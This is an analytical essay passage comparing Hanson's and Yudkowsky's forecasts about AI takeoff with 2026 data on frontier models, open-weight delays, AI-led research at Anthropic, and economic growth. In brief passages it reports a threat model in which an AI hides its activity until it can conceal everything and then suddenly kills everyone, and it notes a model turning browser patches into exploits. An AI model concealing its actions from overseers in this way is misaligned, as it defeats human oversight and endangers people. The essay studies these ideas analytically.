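Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a person's. From 2012 to 2020, the computing that developers used in their largest training runs doubled about every six months. This makes an AI built in a basement look implausible, because a project that needs vast numbers of chips also needs money and suppliers, and outsiders can see it coming. But the gains may still not spread widely, because hardware on this scale keeps out most potential competitors. It favours a small group of rich firms over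 both the lone project and the broad economy.

The blogger found the other predictions harder to judge. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at the board game Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence that an AI could do without the knowledge people had accumulated. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to progress quickly without it. Large language models, which are much more general, learn from a substantial fraction of everything people have written. That supports Hanson, and it also makes it more likely that gains will spread, since much of this writing is available to any developer.

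Yudkowsky expected about ten insights to separate the AI of his day from superhuman AI, while Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements. The blogger thought Hanson was closer to right, partly because the head of OpenAI had described GPT-4 as better than its predecessor in a hundred small ways. Yudkowsky has also said he turned out to be right about how widely simple designs would generalise, but the blogger could not find that prediction stated clearly in the debate.

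Overall, the blogger judged that Hanson had done a little better. One commenter thought Yudkowsky was clearly better on how soon AI would arrive and how general it would be, and Hanson was clearly better on computing power, massive investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. Hanson was right on the points that bear on whether gains stay in one project. But the outcomes so far don't show what happens when AI does much of the work of improving AI, because it did very little of that work in the period the predictions cover.

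### The leading developers in 2026

If one developer were getting further and further ahead of the others, its released models should eventually be much better than theirs. In the spring of 2026, no developer's released models had such a lead. On Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scores about 8 points higher than GPT-5 (August 2025).

| Developer | Model | Released in 2026 | Score | Range of uncertainty |
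|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

The four American firms are so close that all four of their ranges mostly overlap. Other countries also have developers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea, in third place. Several developers compete at the frontier, but in very few countries, which is quite different from both the basement project and Hanson's economy of thousands of firms.

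Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.6 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones is a useful measure of how fast abilities spread. Epoch AI estimates that this delay averaged four months between January and May 2026. That estimate counts an open model as caught up once it is no longer clearly worse, and requiring a higher score raises the delay to six months.

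*How far behind are open models?* finds that open models are four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide, since developers can tune their models to public tests. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the delay at only two to three and a half months by mid-2026, down from nearly ten in December 2024. The two sources also disagree about the trend. The first finds the smallest gap in January 2025, just after the second finds the largest. For hacking ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the delay at six to seven months.

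The gap did not obviously widen in 2026. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which is nearly twice the size of the next-largest open model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those tests, so they probably overstate K3's ability, but an open model that beats a leading closed one on a third of them can hardly be years behind.

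Binder also reports that the cost of reaching a given level of ability is falling, which helps followers keep up. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, scores higher on Epoch AI's index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from nine months earlier, and took about an eighth as much computing to train. But leaders can also use the savings from cheaper training to build better models, so the gap between them and their followers may not narrow.

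Skill at theft, the second route in Hanson's description of an explosion, also spreads. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A leading project that tried to steal resources would face rivals and defenders with fairly similar tools, though it might still have the advantage for the several months before they caught up.

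### How fast a project must grow to outrun copying

These delays can go into the overtaking arithmetic. Suppose everyone else can use each of a project's improvements after a delay L, and can apply it at once to their own much larger resources. The project's advantage is then whatever growth it achieves within one delay. If it doubles every P and starts at a fraction f of the others' size, the most it can reach is

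project / everyone else = f × 2^(L/P)

To draw level, it has to make all the doublings it needs before the first of its improvements leaks out.

| Starting size relative to everyone else | Doublings needed | With a four-month delay, it must double every | With a ten-month delay, it must double every |
|---|---|---|---|
| A millionth | 20 | 6 days | 15 days |
| A hundredth | 6.6 | 18 days | 46 days |
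| A tenth | 3.3 | 37 days | 3 months |

With the delays of 2026, a tiny project would have to double every 6 to 15 days, roughly the rate Hanson forecast for the whole economy in the next growth mode, while the rest of the world grew at its present rate. That demanding condition supports his doubts about the basement project. A firm that already had a tenth of everyone else's capacity could manage with much slower growth. This would not be a local explosion as the two men defined it, because the firm would not have started tiny, but the outcome could be much the same.

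The calculation is rough because test scores don't measure capacity and new methods take time to apply. The delays might also change as growth speeds up. If leads shrink in proportion to the doubling time, as Hanson once suggested, L/P stays the same and faster growth gives the leader no extra advantage. But if the leader stops letting outsiders use its best models, L could become much longer.

### What stays inside the firms

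Epoch AI notes that leading developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its data list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased. Comparisons of released models can therefore miss a developer's lead. Withholding a model also prevents rivals from training on its outputs.

Hanson's objection that secrecy costs revenue still applies, because the leading firms need customers to help pay for their chips. The objection would be weaker if a firm could gain more by using a model for its own research than by selling it. A firm can also do both, selling one model while its researchers use a better one.

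AI now does a substantial share of that research inside Anthropic. The company published figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026 because outsiders otherwise know little about how far AI is building its own successors. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, and took part in more than 90%. About 30,000 AI agents were working at once on the company's main internal platform. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part of the research the company measured.

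This is the first condition for a local explosion to show real movement, since an AI now does much of the work of improving itself. But it is only weak evidence about the gap between growth rates. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports an independent finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If its rivals had kept to their old pace, Anthropic's lead would grow by a month every month, and after ten months it would have grown by as much as the longest of the open-weight delays. If their research had also become twice as fast, the gap in ability between them would grow only as fast as the whole field sped up, and no one would gain time on the others. The finding compares Anthropic only with its own past, so it can't show which case is true.

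On Anthropic's own capability index, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend of the company's earlier models. That trend was rising by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above the same trend. If having the stronger model had greatly sped up Anthropic's research, one might expect the next model to be well above the trend too. This is only a hint, because the two models may differ in size and purpose, and a few months is a short time for such an effect to appear.

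The independent finding came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which Anthropic gave unusual access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Yudkowsky had expected leading projects to keep their discoveries secret, as Anthropic did here. He had also expected the discoveries to work only on a project's own systems, but in that case Anthropic would have had little reason to hide them. They are apparently the kind of knowledge that Hanson thought would spread, though for now the company is preventing that.

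## What the economy shows so far

AI starts a new growth mode only when the whole economy produces more, however much it speeds up research inside a few firms. By late 2026 no such mode had begun. How much this matters depends on what each side expected to see before the change, and both Hanson and Yudkowsky expected official growth figures to look ordinary until shortly before it.

### What should appear first

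Hanson looked for early signs of industry on the assumption that a new growth mode already grows at its own fast rate while it is small. In his sample transition to the next mode, the new mode raises the growth rate in 2041 by 6% of its previous level, which would take growth of 3% to about 3.2%. The year before, the increase is less than 0.4% of that level, too small to detect. World product is therefore a poor place to look for early signs, and it makes more sense to look for something small that doubles very quickly.

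Christiano's test does use world product, which has to grow about 19% a year on average to double in four years. He also predicted that output would double within eight years (9% a year) before it doubled within two (41% a year). *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. AI Impacts checked whether earlier transitions also had a slower doubling before one four times as fast, and the likely exceptions include the spread of farming between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC.

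The test depends heavily on how fast the AI sector grows, though it sounds like a test of smoothness. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can fully replace human work, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year and human output stays at 1, the figures are as follows.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|
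| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Output almost doubles over the first four years, and ordinary growth in human output would make up the shortfall, so this economy passes Christiano's test. Yet its growth rate rises from 2% to 100% in those four years, which most people would find very sudden. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, total output would grow by only about two-thirds in the four years before its first one-year doubling. That economy would fail the test even though its AI output had grown at a constant rate.

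Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the test in September 2021. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought world product tends to return to its trend because regulation and slow adoption hold back any technology that isn't overwhelming. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. He also suggested that an AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing might wait until it could hide everything.

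If he is right, we should expect calm figures, so they can't count against him. His one prediction that growth figures could refute is that world output will not double over four years first.

Growth figures may also reveal a takeoff only when it is too late to change course. One commenter on *against gdp as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* chose 1700 as the time when growth first seemed to be taking off, and argued that the point of no return had already passed by then. In a modern equivalent from the same discussion, American output doubles in 15 years and then again in 7. Only after those 22 years would an observer start to say that the economy might be moving to a faster growth mode.

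### Growth in 2026

World product is not accelerating. It grew 3.5% in 2025 (Hou Xintong, *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, 2026), and in October 2026 the IMF forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027 (Nordqvist, *IMF forecasts 3.1% growth with less room to absorb another shock*, 2026). At 3.1% a year, world product doubles about every 23 years.

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% between July and September 2026, up from 2.2% in the previous quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The bureau had first estimated 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to consumer spending, software and the construction of AI infrastructure.

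| United States, third quarter of 2026 | Change, at an annual rate |
|---|---|
| Total output | 4.3% |
| Consumer spending and private fixed investment together | 5.8% |
| Business investment (first estimate) | 12.7% |
| Computers and related equipment (first estimate) | 37.4% |
| Software (first estimate) | 9.6% |
| Housing investment (first estimate) | −3.3% |
| Output per hour of work | 3.6% |

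The investment figures, from Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026), show a boom, but one strong quarter is little evidence about the growth mode. Brown's chart shows American growth falling from 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.2% two quarters later. Hou reports an IMF forecast of 2.3% for 2026, which is below the American average of 3.1% since 1947 given in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

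### Building AI and using it

Building a data centre adds to output whether or not anyone later finds a good use for it. Much of the recent growth linked to AI comes from this kind of investment. The effect on American output is smaller than the amount invested, because when a company buys imported chips, statisticians count the purchase as investment and then subtract the same amount as an import. Econbrowser concludes that AI investment contributed a lot to growth, but more modestly after allowing for imports.

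The chips count towards world output because they are output in the country that makes them. Hou reports that the IMF expects South Korea's economy to grow by 3.3% in 2026, helped by foreign demand for semiconductors. That is a real gain, but building can sustain growth only if it keeps increasing. If companies spend the same amount on data centres two years running, the second year's spending adds nothing to growth.

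AI use should show up mainly in productivity, because people who get useful help from machines produce more per hour. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that American productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, compared with 0.3% in manufacturing. One would expect this pattern if AI were helping offices more than factories, but productivity can also rise for a few months because demand is strong and firms have not yet hired more staff.

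Year-over-year figures smooth out some of this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* compares the third quarter with the same quarter of 2025. That rise is close to the usual 2% annual growth of American income per person.

It is hard to tell from a figure like this how much AI is contributing. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, a November 2025 post on the blog Windows on Theory, compares Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth with Goldman Sachs's forecast of about 1.5. No one could detect an effect as small as Acemoglu expects in a single year's productivity statistics. An effect as large as Goldman Sachs expects would be visible if the rest of productivity growth stayed near its usual rate, and it is not visible yet.

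The IMF draws the same distinction between building and using. In Hou's account, it says that AI has so far boosted demand, and that it remains to be seen whether higher productivity will turn this into a boost to supply. A new growth mode requires a boost to supply, because an economy can double quickly only if what it builds helps it produce more. The IMF also warns that investment could fall sharply if investors became less hopeful about AI's profits. Growth would then slow even if people were using AI more than ever, so a slump in data-centre construction would not by itself refute Hanson.

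### The small fast sector

Several quantities connected with AI are growing far faster than the economy.

| Quantity | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| World product | 23 years |
| American investment in computers and related equipment | 2.2 years |
| Computing used to train models | 6 months |
| Length of task that models complete | 7 months on METR's earlier estimate, 3.6 months by November 2026 |
| Ability per dollar, once a model has reached that ability | Less than 4 months |

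The figures for training and cost, and the earlier one for task length, come from Windows on Theory. The cost of using a model with a given ability had been falling at least tenfold a year, or halving at least every 3.6 months. METR measures task length as the time a skilled person would need for the longest tasks a model completes half the time. In November 2026 it reported that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours.

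This is the kind of evidence to look for under Hanson's model, but the growth is too slow for his best-known forecast, in which the new mode doubles the economy every week or month. If that forecast is right, the small sector should already be doubling that fast, and nothing in the table is. The figures are consistent with a mode that doubles the economy every few months, as Hanson forecast in 2023, or one that takes a year or more.

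Economic data can't rule out the faster version, because such a sector might be too small for anyone to notice. A sector that doubled every 2.3 weeks could start with annual output of about $110,000, no more than a small shop's, and match today's world product in 16 months, after thirty doublings had multiplied its output about a billionfold. Someone who looked for it two years before that point would find nothing. This makes Hanson's forecast of weekly or monthly doubling very hard to test in advance.

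Revenue is the best measure for comparing AI developers with the whole economy, because revenue and world product are both measured in dollars. This section uses $100 billion as a round figure for the leading developers' annual revenue in 2026. That is roughly a thousandth of world product, so revenue would have to double about ten times to match it (2^10 is 1,024). The example below starts at the end of 2026 and uses two doubling times.

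| | Revenue doubles every year | Revenue doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue at the end of 2028, as a share of 2026 world product | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Revenue at the end of 2030, as a share of 2026 world product | 1.6% | 26% |
| Most it could add to world growth in 2028 | 0.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Most it could add to world growth in 2030 | 0.8 points | 19 points |
| Matches 2026 world product | End of 2036 | End of 2031 |

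If world product keeps growing at about 3% a year rather than staying constant, revenue catches up about five months later in the first case and one to two months later in the second.

The table's additions to growth count every extra dollar of revenue as extra output. Some of it isn't, because developers pay much of their revenue to suppliers of chips and electricity, and customers may pay for AI by spending less on something else. But revenue also excludes what customers gain from a model beyond its price, which may be a lot. The table is a more reliable guide to when AI could become visible in world growth than to how much it would add.

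If AI output doubles every year, it would hardly affect world growth before 2030, and a sceptic could reasonably say that nothing unusual was happening. If it doubles every six months, the effect would be small in 2028 and enormous by 2030. The six-month case would also fail Christiano's test, because AI output would quadruple every year.

### Why the sector may slow down

The best reason not to extrapolate these trends is Hanson's own warning that the size of the economy slows almost every fast-growing process. A sector that makes up a thousandth of the economy can double by taking workers, electricity and money from the rest. This is much harder for a sector that makes up a tenth, and impossible for one that makes up more than half unless total output rises. A sector's early doublings are therefore weak evidence about whether it will keep doubling at the same pace once it is a large share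 of the economy.

Some signs of pressure are already visible. Rainey reports that investment in data centres has squeezed out home building. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, notes that housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters and blames high mortgage rates. Both could be right, since heavy borrowing for data centres may help keep rates high. Hou reports that the rising cost of memory chips has started to affect the prices of other goods, and that the IMF thinks limits on energy could weaken the AI boom.

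Computing is a discouraging precedent. Hanson thought it might be an exception, but computers' share of American business income peaked at about 4.3%. AI revenue would reach a similar share of world product after between five and six more doublings, in 2032 if it doubles every year or in 2029 if it doubles every six months. It may well pass that level, because AI can do a wider range of work than earlier computers could. Until it does, it will probably be hard to tell whether AI will transform growth or only become a large sector.

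Falling prices held down computers' share of spending, and they could do the same for AI. If customers spend twice as much on AI each year while the price of a given ability falls tenfold, they can buy 20 times as much of that ability as the year before. That is a doubling every 2.8 months, even though AI's share of spending has only doubled over the year. Economists who expect weak links to keep growth ordinary would predict this pattern. So whether the sector is growing fast enough for Hanson's model depends partly on whether one measures the work it does or the money it earns.

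### Task length is not output

The length of tasks that models can complete is the most striking of these figures and the easiest to misread. Doubling that length from 8 hours to 16 does not double anyone's output. The user may not need such long tasks done, or may have to spend hours checking the result.

The measure also depends on how often the model has to succeed. Windows on Theory reports that GPT-5 could do tasks of 2 hours and 17 minutes with a 50% success rate, but only tasks of 26 minutes with an 80% rate. Closing that gap takes about 2.4 doublings, or 17 months at METR's earlier pace and about 9 months at the newer one. Most of METR's tasks are in software, with clear instructions and results that are easy to score. The post suggests that the messiness of real work may shorten the tasks a model can handle by some fixed proportion, which would delay the effects of AI without slowing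 the trend.

To connect task length with output, the post assumes that tasks become rarer in proportion to their length. For example, half as many tasks take at least two days as take at least one. Each time the task length machines can handle doubles, the share of work they can't do halves. With a doubling time of six months, machines would go from doing half of the tasks in an industry to doing 97% in two years. At METR's newer pace, this would take about 14 months.

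The post calls this assumption extremely aggressive, because a company may take years to adopt what a model can already do. The history of automation also suggests slow adoption. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year since 1950, a rate at which the share left to people halves every 40 years. If task length doubled every six months and translated directly into automation, the pace would have to be about 80 times faster. There is no sign of this in productivity growth across the American economy, which is 2.1%.

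More capable machines also need other capital to work with. In another calculation from the post, if the stock of buildings and equipment stays the same, adding 10 million AI workers to an American workforce of 160 million raises output by about 4%, and doubling the workforce raises it by about 50%. Even a very large AI workforce would need many new buildings and machines before the economy could double repeatedly, so the construction delays that Binder studied would still apply.

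### What could separate the views by 2030

The figures so far best fit the weak-link view, which predicts both rapid progress in AI and ordinary growth for decades. But they also fit Yudkowsky's view, which predicts calm until the end, and Hanson's, in which total growth responds late. Continuous acceleration fits less well, given how little growth has responded since the 1960s, though it could resume if machines make up for slower population growth. Data from the next few years could help more in distinguishing these views.

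| Result by the end of 2030 | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| World growth is still 3–4%, and AI revenue has levelled off at a few percent of world product | Weak links |
| World growth is still 3–4%, and AI revenue is still doubling every year | None of the views over the others |
| World growth has risen for several years to 8% or more | A gradual acceleration, and the early part of Christiano's forecast |
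| World growth has jumped from under 5% to over 20% within two years | A growth-mode transition |
| One AI project has overpowered everyone else while growth looked ordinary | A local intelligence explosion |

The second result is quite likely if revenue keeps growing. In the yearly example, AI would still be only 1.6% of world product, so its effect would be hard to detect. The slow version of continuous acceleration would be just as hard to detect. On Roodman's curve, fitted to today's growth, the rate would rise from 3.1% to only about 3.3% in four years, a smaller change than the IMF expects between 2026 and 2027.

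We are unlikely to know the result of Christiano's test by the end of 2030. If world product grows by 3.4% in 2027, as the IMF expects, it would have to grow by about 25% in each of the next three years to double by then. If it did, Yudkowsky's prediction would have been wrong, and economists who expect bottlenecks to keep growth ordinary would have been even further off.

The growth of AI revenue should give an earlier indication than world product. At the end of 2028, AI revenue would be about $400 billion a year in the slower example and $1.6 trillion in the faster one. Company accounts would show that difference clearly, while world growth that year would differ by only about one percentage point.
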